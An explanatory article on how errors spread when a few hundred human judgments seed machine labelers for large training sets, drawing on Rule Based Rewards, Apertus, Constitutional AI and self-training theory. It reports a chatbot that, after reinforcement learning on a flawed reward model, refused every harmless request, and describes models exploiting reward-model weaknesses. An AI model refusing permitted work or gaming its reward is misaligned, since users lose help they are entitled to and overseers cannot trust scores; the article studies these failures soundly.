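# Error amplification when a few human judgments seed large machine-labeled training sets

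## What does it mean to grow a large training set from a few human judgments?

Many machine-learning systems have to make distinctions that depend on human judgment, such as whether a message is harmful, respectful, or politically contentious. Asking people about every example would cost too much, so developers collect a few hundred human judgments, build a model that reproduces them, and use that model to label hundreds of thousands or millions of more examples. They then train other models on these examples. Error amplification is the growth of a mistake along this chain. A misunderstanding in the first few hundred judgments can lead to more numerous or more serious errors in the final system. It can also disappear, because a model trained on many imperfect labels is sometimes more accurate than the labels.

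The practice is now common. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook on the later stages of training language models, describes models that write new prompts, answer them, compare the answers and filter the results. Alpaca, an instruction dataset from 2023, held 52,000 prompts; its successors Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 hold more than a million each. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to supply the benchmarks and reference labels for evaluating machine-made data.

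### From seed set to student

The process begins with a seed set, a small collection of human judgments from which a model, called the labeler, learns a concept such as "respectful." Written rules can replace or accompany the judgments. Developers train some labelers by adjusting their parameters to fit the seed examples. A simpler method leaves the parameters of an existing large language model unchanged. Developers write an instruction that describes the concept, compare the model's answers with the seed judgments, and reword the instruction until the two mostly agree. Most of this labeler's understanding of the concept comes from its earlier training on general text, and the seed judgments only steer and check it.

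The labeler then assigns each example in the large dataset a pseudo-label, which is a label produced by a model and treated as true in later training. A model that trains on pseudo-labels is called a student. In work on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, the labeler is called a teacher. A student can also be stronger than its labeler, and if it then outperforms the labeler, this is called weak-to-strong generalization. Self-training means training a model on labels from itself or an earlier version. Training on earlier models' output over several generations can degrade the models, a failure known as model collapse.

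Chatbot developers often add a reward model, which scores responses and whose scores another model trains to raise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard form. People see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each response a number r, and training fits those numbers so that

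P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the difference between scores matters. If A and B have equal scores, each should be chosen half the time, and if A leads by two points, it should be chosen about 88% of the time. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons in place of people, so the reward model is itself a student trained on pseudo-labels in the form of preferences. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores, so a mistake in the seed set can pass through two rounds of training on machine output instead of one.

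### Rule Based Rewards, stage by stage

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system that shows each step from a few human judgments to a large training set, with the numbers involved. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would refuse dangerous requests briefly and without moralizing, and would not refuse harmless ones. They started from a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, the policy called for compliance, a short plain refusal, or (for users at risk of harming themselves) an empathetic refusal. They turned the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's values, and wrote rules that rank the combinations of answers. Every later stage depends on those statements. If none of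 them covers some quality of a good refusal, the rule-based part of the reward cannot reflect it.

The researchers then labeled a seed set of 518 responses by hand, marking which statements were true of each: 268 were responses to requests that deserved compliance, 132 to requests that deserved a plain refusal and 118 to requests that deserved an empathetic refusal. They used this set to tune the prompts for a grader, a language model that does the labeling by estimating the probability that each statement is true. Accuracy averaged 93.6% with the largest model as grader and 43.8% with the smallest, which was built with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. The prompts were tuned against the same 518 responses in both cases, so the gap came from what each model had learned in its earlier training.

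Accuracy also varied around the average, which matters for any concept of manners. The largest grader was right 99.2% of the time on insulting language but 91.2% on judgmental language, which depends more on tone than on vocabulary. It was right only 82.9% of the time on whether a response fully complied with the request. All these figures come from the same set that the researchers had used to tune the prompts, so they probably overstate the grader's accuracy.

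An automated process using a moderation model had already gathered about 6,700 prompts and labeled each with the type of response it should get. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the plain-refusal labels and 96% of the empathetic-refusal labels, so they disputed about one in seven of the "comply" labels. On those prompts, the reward can favor the wrong behavior even if the grader detects apologies perfectly, because the reward depends on the label.

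For each prompt a model then wrote four responses, one ideal and the rest flawed in chosen ways, while the grader, the moderation model and other filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The ideal ones doubled as examples for the chatbot to imitate. Mu and colleagues used the full set, some 27,000 responses, to fit a simple sum:

total reward = ordinary reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

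Each φ is a probability derived from the grader, each w is a weight, and n is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of request. The fitting procedure penalizes any pair in which the better-ranked response does not score at least one point higher than the worse one. With so few weights, the procedure can reduce the overall influence of an unreliable statement, but it cannot correct the grader's mistakes on particular messages.

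In the last stage, the chatbot produced new responses to the prompts, and the grader's judgments went directly into the reward. The researchers skipped the usual step of training a separate reward model on the rules because they worried that doing so would lose detail. Skipping it removes one transfer of the rules between models, but also leaves the grader as the only model applying the rules while the chatbot is trained on them.

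On balance, the method worked better than training on human labels. In a blind human evaluation, the rule-trained chatbot avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A chatbot trained on annotators' safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. When the researchers cut the annotators' data to 518 responses as well, that chatbot did slightly worse than both of the others on each measure, but the comparison is rough because different people had labeled the two sets. A small seed set with a capable labeler can therefore beat a larger set of direct human labels, at least where the concept can be split into statements that are easy to check.

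The automated part of the evaluation used the same grader that had supplied the reward. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that errors in the evaluation and the reward might therefore be correlated, so they added human evaluators. These evaluators were members of the research team with long experience of the policy. They could tell whether the chatbot followed the policy but were poorly placed to notice a fault in the policy itself. The paper also warns that moving the feedback from people to language models may magnify biases the models already have.

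### Choosing a labeler: the Apertus project

Human labels can also be used to choose among candidate labelers. Apertus is an open language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its builders wanted to handle ideologically controversial prompts separately from those with one correct answer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected volunteers' labels on a representative subset to evaluate and calibrate candidate classifiers, chose one based on the language model Qwen3-32B, and ran it over the complete dataset. That paper places this work in the fine-tuning stage, while the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), places it in the preparation of prompts for the preference training that follows.

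The technical report describes 800 volunteer labels, which the best combination of prompt and model matched 73% of the time. Pairs of volunteers agreed in 66% of comparisons, and all the volunteers agreed on 52% of the items. Part of the 27% mismatch is therefore labeler error, and part comes from the ambiguity of "controversial", which had no single meaning even among volunteers from two Swiss universities. The classifier processed at least 380,537 prompts, the number that ended up in the non-controversial group alone. If the 27% mismatch held for those prompts, more than 100,000 labels would differ from what the volunteers would have chosen.

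Those labels determined how the candidate responses to each prompt were scored. An existing reward model scored responses to non-controversial prompts. Qwen3-32B scored responses to controversial ones from 1 to 9 for adherence to the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 written articles on matters such as respectful communication and human agency. Qwen3-32B had also sorted the prompts, and it was one of five models that wrote the candidate responses. If it fails to recognize some of what Swiss residents find contentious, nothing in this arrangement would obviously reveal the error.

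The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. But the survey covered only the articles, and people can agree that a chatbot should treat users with courtesy and still disagree with a model's judgment of a particular reply. A slide presentation by the supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), describes the model's behavior as trained "without direct human feedback". Labelers can also be reused for later models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the successor model's text pipeline reuses the first version's toxicity filters.

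### Written principles as the seed

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, goes furthest in this direction because its seed consists of written principles and it used no human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic describes two phases in an early post on the constitution of its model Claude. In the first, the model criticizes and revises its own responses using the principles and a few worked examples, then trains on the revisions. In the second, a model compares responses and picks the less harmful one according to the principles, and those choices replace human feedback in reinforcement learning.

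A model has to interpret a principle before it can use it to label anything. Mu and colleagues objected that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model much discretion over what counts as harm. The labeler's prior training then supplies most of the concept, and no human example contradicts a mistake in it. Constitutions have since grown much longer. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2022 constitution had fewer than 350 words, and Anthropic has used the method for every Claude model since. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the 2026 constitution.

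When Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. This data can be used to train future versions of Claude, so one generation of the model can be the labeler for the next. Human judgment still enters at other points. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

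Outside experiments with similar chains differ in how many models interpret the constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents describing the constitution's rules, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which the rules apply. A smaller open model answered the questions with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers kept the answers consistent with the rules and trained on them without the constitution in the prompt, so that the student had to learn the rules from the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged new answers during reinforcement learning. *Constitutional adapters* used a single model, Claude Opus 5, as generator, rewriter and scorer. That is simpler to run, but a misreading of the constitution at the writing stage is likely to pass the scoring stage too.

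### An example with numbers

A hypothetical company wants to detect chatbot messages that are "disrespectful to the user". Its staff judge 500 messages, and a labeler trained on these judgments assigns pseudo-labels to 1,000,000 more. Of these pseudo-labels, 4%, or 40,000, are wrong, and the errors are distributed very unevenly.

| Kind of message | Messages | Wrong pseudo-labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
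| Blunt but friendly | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
| All others | 950,000 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4% |

One percentage point of the error is random label error, 10,000 mistakes that nothing in the text predicts. The other three points are systematic label error, which follows a pattern that a student can learn. They come from blunt but friendly messages such as "No, wrong cable. Use the short one and you're set." The labeler marks most of these as disrespectful, although the user would not mind them. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but its accuracy on these messages is below 50%.

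Suppose the company pays for audit labels, new human judgments that check the labeler and play no part in its initial training. A random sample of 500 messages would contain about 20 errors, some 15 of them on blunt messages. Measured accuracy would again be 96%, and the company would notice the pattern only if somebody read the 20 errors together or counted blunt messages separately.

Whether a student can avoid repeating such errors depends partly on expansion, which holds when any small group of wrongly labeled examples has many correctly labeled neighbors. The messages most similar to a scattered mistake usually have correct labels, but those most similar to a blunt message are mostly other blunt messages, 60% of which have the wrong label.

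### Where the seed set goes wrong

The original 500 judgments included about 25 blunt but friendly messages, and the simplest explanation for the labeler's errors on such messages is that 25 were too few to learn from. Friendly and contemptuous messages can both use short sentences and imperatives and omit pleasantries. A labeler can therefore fit the great majority of the seed set with the rule "curt means disrespectful" and get only a handful of examples wrong. Twenty-five cases are also too few to measure the error rate precisely. A labeler with a true error rate of 60% on this group could easily show anything between 40% and 80% on a sample of that size.

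The seed set can also miss a kind of case entirely. A random sample of 500 messages will almost certainly include some from a group that makes up 5% of the data. But if a group makes up only 0.2%, as affectionate teasing in one regional dialect might, the sample has about a 37% chance of containing none, and the large dataset would still contain about 2,000 such messages. The labeler has to treat them like whatever they resemble, and its error rate on the seed set won't reveal any resulting mistakes.

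More examples do not help if the concept is defined wrongly. If the company's guidelines define respect as the presence of greetings and thanks, careful staff will mark blunt messages as disrespectful every time, and a model trained on 5,000 of their judgments will learn that mistake more firmly than one trained on 500. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators who ranked responses to users in distress preferred the ones that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. The annotators were doing their best with instructions that did not cover this case. A wrong definition is the hardest fault to catch with audit labels, because auditors who work from the same guidelines will make the same mistake.

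### Three meanings of amplification

People use the word "amplification" for three different effects, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

In amplification by volume, the error rate stays the same while the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of labels. At a 4% error rate, a set of 500 labels contains 20 mistakes, which one person can reread in a morning. A million labels contain 40,000 mistakes, which nobody will reread. Adding labels this way doesn't distort the concept further, but the mistakes now reach every system that trains on the dataset or reuses the labeler.

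Amplification in the student is a stronger claim, that the student has a higher error rate than the labeler that taught it. This might happen if the labeler decides against blunt messages 60% of the time and the student learns to do so every time. To establish amplification, a researcher must compare both models with correct human judgments. Agreement with the pseudo-labels is not enough, because a student that agrees with all of them has copied all 40,000 mistakes, and any disagreements may be corrections.

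Amplification by optimization happens when training actively seeks out the mistakes. Reinforcement learning changes a chatbot so that it produces more of whatever scores well, and what scores well includes responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues describe how a model can drift away from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without becoming any better. The usual safeguard is to maximize

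expected reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how much the chatbot's probabilities over responses have shifted and τ sets the price of shifting them. The penalty limits the search without removing what the search can find. An error rate measured on a fixed dataset also loses much of its meaning here, because the chatbot's responses no longer resemble that dataset. If the company in the example penalized its chatbot for messages marked disrespectful, the chatbot could learn to pad every direct answer with pleasantries, although blunt but friendly messages were only 5% of the original data.

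Mu and colleagues ran into this effect with the human-labeled data for their comparison chatbot. Their annotators had ranked responses to harmless requests, but only a third of that data included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Across the safety data, which made up 1% of the reward model's training data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. After reinforcement learning, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, so it also got a perfect safety score. The researchers discovered the gap only after that run and fixed it by hand, replacing one flawed response to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The chatbot they trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything.

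## When does a model correct the mistakes in its machine-made labels?

Students often turn out more accurate than the pseudo-labels they learned from, even though training rewards them for agreeing with wrong labels as well as correct ones. Nothing in the dataset shows which labels are wrong, so a student that disagreed with some of them could just as easily spoil correct labels as repair wrong ones. This stage adds no new human judgments, so the extra accuracy has to come from the unlabeled examples, and in particular from the similarities among them.

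People used the effect long before they could explain it. Scudder studied pattern-recognition machines that learn from their own decisions in 1965. Yarowsky applied the idea to language in 1995, sorting the uses of ambiguous words by meaning from a few starting examples. Lee applied it to deep neural networks in 2013, using the network's most confident answer on each unlabeled example as a "pseudo-label", a term that dates from that work. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out that a model that labels all the unlabeled data at once and retrains on it should perform just like the original. Something besides the labels must therefore make the retrained model differ from the original.

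### Expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, describe one way a student model can correct mistakes in its pseudo-labels. They train the student to match the pseudo-labels and also to give the same answer when an example changes slightly. A slight change might be a small shift in an image's pixel values or a paraphrase of a message. Two examples are neighbors if slight changes can turn both into the same example, and the neighborhood of a group consists of its members and all their neighbors.

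A class, such as all the messages that really are respectful, has expansion with factor c if every small group V within it satisfies

share of the class in V's neighborhood ≥ c × share of the class in V,

or if the neighborhood already covers the whole class. "Small" means no larger than the share of a class that the labeler gets wrong, taking the class where it does worst. The shares refer to everything people might write, and not only to the messages in the dataset. Even a million messages will contain few pairs that are close paraphrases of each other, so a method that simply looked up the nearest labeled message would gain little. A trained model can do better because it also has to answer for the messages that lie between those in the dataset.

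The result needs one more quantity, μ, which is the share of examples whose true label changes under some allowed slight change. For photographs of dogs and trucks it is close to zero. Wei and colleagues proved that the student that best combines matching with consistency satisfies

student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeler error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

The proof requires c to be above 3 and the labeler to mislabel less than a third of every class. It also caps the c used in the formula at 1 divided by the labeler's error rate in its worst class.

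### Why repeating a mistake is costly

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 messages have wrong pseudo-labels, that c is 9 and μ is zero, and that the student always gives neighbors the same answer. A student that got every message right would disagree with exactly 100 pseudo-labels. Training is meant to minimize these disagreements, so the trained student should have at most 100.

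Now suppose that the student repeats 20 of the labeler's mistakes and corrects the other 80. Expansion guarantees that those 20 messages have a neighborhood of at least 180 messages in the same class. At most 100 of the 180 can have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 80 have correct ones. The student has to give these 80 the same wrong answer as their neighbors, so it disagrees with their pseudo-labels as well as with the 80 wrong ones it corrected. Training would therefore have selected the student that got everything right, because that student disagrees with only 100 pseudo-labels and this one disagrees with at least 160.

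A student that repeats k mistakes has at least (9k − 100) + (100 − k) = 8k disagreements. It can have at most 100, so k is at most 12.5. Corrections account for 100 − k of the disagreements, and each new mistake is also a disagreement, so the student can make at most k new mistakes. Its total is therefore at most 2k = 25 mistakes in 1,000, or 2.5%, which matches the formula's result for a labeler error of 10%.

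The next table adds a μ of 0.2% and varies the expansion factor. The labeler is wrong 10% of the time in every class.

| Expansion factor c | Part due to labeler error | Part due to μ | Upper limit on student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5% | 0.45% | about 3% |
| 3.5 | 8% | 0.56% | about 8.6% |
| Just above 3 | about 10% | about 0.6% | about 10.6% |

With these numbers, the formula guarantees an improvement only if c is above roughly 3.1. If the labeler is wrong 10% of the time, c is capped at 10, so the lowest limit the formula can give on student error is about 2.7%. These are worst-case limits, so a student's error can be lower, and a student can improve even where the formula doesn't guarantee it.

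In the running example, this argument applies to the 10,000 scattered mistakes but not to the 30,000 on blunt but friendly messages. Suppose every neighbor of a blunt message is another blunt message. The 30,000 mislabeled ones then have a neighborhood of at most 50,000, an expansion factor of at most 1.7. A student that treats all 50,000 alike can mark them respectful and disagree with 30,000 pseudo-labels, or mark them disrespectful and disagree with only 20,000. Training favors the second option, which raises the number of mistakes from 30,000 to 50,000. Consistency therefore reduces mistakes where correct labels locally outnumber wrong ones, and adds mistakes where they don't. Because wrong pseudo-labels can mislead the student in this way, Wei and colleagues require c to be above 3, whereas a related result without pseudo-labels needs only c above 1.

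### Tests on images

Expansion is hard to observe in an ordinary dataset because most of the neighbors are missing from it. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator that can produce as many pictures as needed. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, trucks and fruit, and it mislabeled 6.26% of new images. For each of 200 other images per category, they then searched for a nearly identical picture that the classifier mislabeled, and they found one for 20% of the images. The mislabeled images therefore had a neighborhood about three times their own size. This supports the expansion assumption but doesn't prove it, because expansion has to hold for every small group of images and the test measured only one.

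The classifier then labeled 10,000 more images per category, and a new model trained on those labels with a consistency penalty. Accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%, which removed almost a third of the errors. The new model was more likely to fix a mislabeled image if it was very close to a correctly labeled one. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a general improvement in the classifier would not obviously depend on distance.

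A second set of experiments separated the effect of consistency from that of the pseudo-labels by having a model trained on one kind of image label another kind. A model trained on plain handwritten digits recognized 57.3% of digits on colored backgrounds. A new model trained on its pseudo-labels recognized 60.7%, and adding a consistency penalty raised this to 79.8%. Further refinements, which included ignoring some of the pseudo-labels that the new model fitted worst, raised it to 93.8%. Pseudo-labels alone helped in all six pairs of datasets, but usually by much less than the full method.

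The first model was wrong on 42.7% of the colored digits, so it must have been wrong on more than a third of at least one class. The theorem therefore didn't apply, but the student still improved greatly. On photographs of house numbers, the same kind of labeler started at 35.8% accuracy, and the full method reached only 46.8%. All these figures are each model's best result at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

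### Film reviews and a two-word rule

Wei and colleagues' result assumes a student that is consistent across whole neighborhoods, which takes special training. Students without such training also outperform their labelers, so Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved results for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors. Their results also cover labelers that skip some examples, as a simple rule or a model with low confidence might.

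Their first result concerns the examples that the labeler did label. It is easiest to read for a student that is fully consistent and fits the pseudo-labels reasonably well. If α is the labeler's error rate within a class, then

student error ≤ disagreement with the pseudo-labels + α × (1 − 1.5c).

Here c measures how closely the correctly labeled examples in a class connect to the wrongly labeled ones, and it is on a different scale from the factor in the earlier theorem. If c is 1, any large group containing, say, half of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least half of the wrongly labeled ones. If c is near 0, the mislabeled examples are cut off from the rest, and the formula adds the labeler's errors to the student's disagreements without allowing for any correction. When a student disagrees with its labels about as often as the labeler is wrong, as it typically does,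 the formula guarantees an improvement once c is above two-thirds.

The second result covers the skipped examples, for which the student saw no label at all. If these have neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled examples, a mistake on a skipped example tends to force mistakes on labeled ones, where it appears as disagreement. For a fully consistent student,

error on skipped examples ≤ (disagreement − cα) / (c × (1 − 2α)),

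apart from a small minimum, because very small groups need not expand. With a labeler error of 10%, a disagreement of 12% and a c of 0.8, the limit is about 6%.

To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, half for training and half for testing. The labeler was a rule that marked a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabeled. The rule labeled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

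| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the two-word rule | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Limit on student error from the theory | 5% | 37% |
| Student error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected mistakes where measured expansion was high but not where it was low. The rise from 33% to 35% is weak evidence of harm, because the student's error on positive reviews varied by several points from run to run and averaged about 31% over the five runs, slightly lower than the rule's. This suggests that training fixed more than half the mistakes on negative reviews and made no reliable difference on positive ones. That result matches the theorem of Wei and colleagues, whose expansion condition held for the negative reviews and failed for the positive ones.

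An example from the paper shows how a student can correct the rule's mistakes. A reviewer who disliked a film called watching it "an incredible burden", and the rule labeled the review positive. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" barely changes the meaning, but the rule then labels the review correctly. SentenceBERT represents the two versions similarly, so a student that uses its representations and reproduces the wrong label on one will tend to get the other wrong too. A second student was given only the words each review contained, so it could reproduce the rule exactly from "incredible" and "horrible". It did, with the same error rates as the rule and an overall accuracy of 50.1%.

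The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% accuracy overall, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. Most of its correct predictions were on the 94% of reviews that the rule had skipped, where it correctly classified about 86% of the negative reviews and 75% of the positive ones. For a company with a narrow but fairly accurate labeling rule, being able to classify the skipped reviews may matter more than correcting existing labels.

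The test covers one dataset and two classes, so it provides very little evidence of how well measured expansion predicts correction. Finding the group with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers used the lowest value among the five trained students, which may be too optimistic. The measurement also required true labels to identify the wrong pseudo-labels and to check whether each paraphrase had kept its sentiment, so a developer who has only pseudo-labels cannot run it.

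### A labeler that is good enough

The results so far describe a single round of training. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) covers many rounds of self-training in a much simpler setting. The data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, and the model separates them with a flat boundary. In each round, the model labels a fresh batch of points and adjusts the boundary using those labels. Correctly labeled points turn the boundary toward the best position, and wrongly labeled points turn it away.

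If the first labeler's error is below a certain constant threshold, the correct labels have the stronger effect in every round, and self-training can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. Above the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee. Getting below it can take little human labeling. When the clouds are far enough apart, the number of human labels needed grows with the number of features in the data, but not with the final accuracy wanted. Further improvement comes from unlabeled examples, and halving the remaining gap to the best accuracy takes about four times as many of them.

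The threshold in the proof is very strict. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, the formula requires the labeler's error rate to be below 0.2%, far lower than that of any labeler described in the first section. Proofs often use loose constants, so the real threshold is probably much higher. But even a higher threshold can be impossible to meet if the classes overlap heavily. If the centers of two Gaussian clouds are only two standard deviations apart, no labeler can do better than the ideal boundary, which is wrong about 16% of the time.

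### A gap between the classes

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied classes with no gap between them. In their model, each example lies some distance from a midpoint, on a side set by its class, with random noise added. If that distance can be arbitrarily small, the two classes can merge into a single bell-shaped cloud. When they do, a student that fits a flat boundary to the pseudo-labels by ordinary least squares learns exactly the labeler's boundary, even with unlimited unlabeled data, so it neither corrects the labeler's mistakes nor adds to them.

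If every example keeps a minimum distance from the midpoint, the student's boundary can improve exponentially with the square of that gap relative to the noise, as long as the labeler's boundary already points roughly the right way. Amini and colleagues describe the same idea more generally, saying that methods of this kind assume that examples in a dense region share a label and that the boundary runs through a sparse region.

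The negative result depends on the fitting method. Oymak and Gulcu also showed that penalizing large weights or stopping training early restores an improvement even without a gap. When the noise is as strong as the signal, stopping after one step would reduce a boundary's error from 45 degrees to about 27. Both methods favor the direction in which the data vary most. In this model that direction also separates the classes, but in real data it may not. The paper gives an example dataset in which the widest gap cuts across the intended classes, so a model that splits the data at that gap would learn the wrong groups.

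### Gradual and disputed concepts

The label "disrespectful" fits several of these assumptions poorly, most directly the assumption that μ is small. With a labeler error of 10% and an expansion factor c of 9, the guarantee of improvement disappears once μ exceeds about 3.3%. A message counts toward μ if any of the allowed rewordings would change its true label, and a small change in wording often affects whether a message is respectful. Adding "again" to "No, wrong cable" may be enough. The company could lower μ by permitting only very cautious paraphrases, but each message would then have fewer neighbors, which would lower c too. Keeping μ low and c high at the same time may be much harder for tone than for telling dogs from trucks.

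A gap between the classes is also unlikely. People write messages at every degree of politeness, so there is no reason to expect few messages near the boundary between polite and disrespectful. Chatbot messages are more likely to divide mainly by topic, length, formality or dialect. Amini and colleagues report that unlabeled data help only when the distribution of the examples is related to the concept. If the strongest pattern in the data is formality, a student model that tends to learn strong patterns may get better at detecting formality but worse at recognizing respect.

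The theorems of Wei and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues assume that every example has one true label, which is a problem for disputed concepts. The Apertus labeler differed from the volunteers on 27% of labels. Suppose the volunteers' labels were the truth. If the mismatches fell equally on both classes, the highest usable expansion factor would be 3.7, and the limit on student error would be about 20% even with μ at zero. If they fell mostly on one class, the labeler could easily be wrong on more than a third of that class, and the theorem would no longer apply. Where people disagree, training for consistency would also tend to favor whichever judgment was more common among nearby pseudo-labels.

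Training can still correct scattered mistakes in clearer cases, such as threats and warm thanks, because they are far from any plausible boundary. But a clear true label is not enough if most of the similar examples are mislabeled too, as with the blunt but friendly messages.

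## Which labeling mistakes does the trained model keep?

More pseudo-labels help a student with scattered mistakes but not with mistakes like those on the blunt but friendly messages. The reason is easiest to see if each pseudo-label is a number, 1 for "disrespectful" and 0 for "respectful", made up of three parts:

pseudo-label = truth + bias + noise.

The bias is the labeler's average error on messages of one kind, and it corresponds to systematic label error. The noise is whatever remains, and it averages zero within that kind. Suppose a student gives the same answer to m such messages. The answer that best fits their pseudo-labels, by squared error, is their average, and its expected squared error is

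bias² + (variance of the noise) / m.

As m grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and the bias term stays where it was.

For blunt but friendly messages, the true label is 0 and the pseudo-labels average 0.6, so the bias is 0.6. Individual pseudo-labels have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so an average over 25 of them typically misses 0.6 by about 0.1, and an average over 50,000 by about 0.002. The extra labels give the student a far more precise estimate of how the labeler treats blunt messages, but no information about how users take them.

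Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels also shift the average slightly. If the labeler gets 1% of rude messages wrong at random, the labels for rude messages average 0.99 instead of 1. This does no harm when the student has to choose one label, because it chooses the more common one and 0.99 is still far above one half. If each label is wrong independently of the others, more data makes the student more likely to choose the label the labeler gives most often, whether that label is right or wrong.

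| Similar messages | Most labels wrong, if the labeler errs 40% of the time | Most labels wrong, if it errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much the pattern of labeling mistakes matters when their number stays the same. They flipped just enough true labels to match the error rate of a weak model. In separate versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, or on the examples that a strong model was most confident about and got right. The accuracy of the students trained on these labels varied widely. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training because they did not learn the flips. Text length is a very simple pattern to learn, and when the longest texts had the wrong labels,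 students picked up the mistakes much faster than they picked up a real weak model's mistakes.

### The running example, completed

How many mistakes the company's student makes depends on how finely it distinguishes one blunt message from another.

| Model | Scattered mistakes | Mistakes on blunt messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |
| Student that copies the labeler's choice on each blunt message | 0 | 30,000 | 3% |
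| Student that gives every blunt message the more common label | 0 | 50,000 | 5% |

To reach 3%, a student has to detect whatever in the wording led the labeler to mark some blunt messages and not others. A student that ignores such details is more accurate than the labeler on 95% of the messages, though it gets every blunt but friendly one wrong.

Small changes in the labeler can have large effects on the smoothing student. If the labeler were wrong on 40% of blunt messages instead of 60%, its overall error rate would fall from 4% to 3%, but the student's would fall from 5% to zero because most blunt messages would now be labeled correctly.

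The company could not discover the problem by testing the student on held-out pseudo-labels. The student with a 5% error rate would score 97%, because it disagrees with the labeler only on the 10,000 scattered labeling mistakes and the 20,000 blunt messages that the labeler got right. A perfect student would score lower, at 96%, because it would disagree with all 40,000 of the labeler's mistakes.

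Whether the student improves on the labeler also depends on how the company measures error. Suppose the smoothing student reports a probability instead of a decision. It gives each blunt message a probability of about 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36, while the labeler's yes-or-no answers on those messages have an average squared error of 0.6. Over the whole dataset, average squared error falls from 0.04 for the labeler to about 0.018 for the student, even though the share of wrong decisions rises from 4% to 5%. Much of the theory on inherited mistakes uses squared error, so wrong decisions may increase even when a theorem guarantees improvement.

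### Errors within the student's reach

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derived an exact formula for the squared error that a student inherits. Their student computes a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights, as a neural network does when a developer retrains only its last layer. Such a student can represent only some functions of the text. With unlimited pseudo-labels, ordinary least-squares training makes it learn whichever of these is closest to the labeler's function.

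The derivation splits every function into a part that the student can represent and a remainder at right angles to it. The student reproduces the representable part of the truth plus the representable part of the labeler's error. It misses the remainder of the truth, and would miss it even with perfect labels. This unavoidable loss is the floor, A. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem:

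labeler's risk = (representable part of its error)² + (remainder of its error)²

student's risk = A + (representable part of the labeler's error)².

The student filters out the remainder of the labeler's error but adds A to its risk, meaning its average squared error, so it beats the labeler exactly when the squared remainder is larger than A. Lang and colleagues expressed a similar idea in terms of expansion, where the student corrects those of the labeler's mistakes that it cannot fit without making others.

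Li and Cai illustrate the formula with two sets of labelers and a floor of 2. The average squared error of the labelers is 5 in both sets.

| Labeler | Squared error | Can the student represent the error? | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, less accurate | 8 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Set A, more accurate | 2 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
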